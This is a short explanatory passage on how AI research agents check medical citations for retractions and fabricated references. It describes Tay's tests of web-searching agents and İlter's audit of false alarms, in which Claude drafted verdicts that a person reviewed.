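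In Tay's tests, the deep-research agents from OpenAI and Google did well by searching the open web, but a strict allowlist might block the news stories and blog posts that reveal a retraction. A developer can avoid this problem by having the software query Crossref and PubMed directly, even if those sites aren't on the list of sources the model may cite.

None of these tests measured whether the checks make an agent's medical answers more accurate, and no published study appears to have done so. There also seems to be no test of an agent that traces a review's trials and recalculates the result before answering.

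İlter's audit gives the best measurement of false alarms, though only for identifying documents. The automated first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were fabricated. It missed the other eight fabrications because their titles resembled those of real papers. Finding all 13 took a second automated search and a review of 326 references, in which Claude drafted the verdicts and İlter checked them. An agent that rejected every source its software couldn't match would have rejected about nine usable references for each fabricated one it caught.
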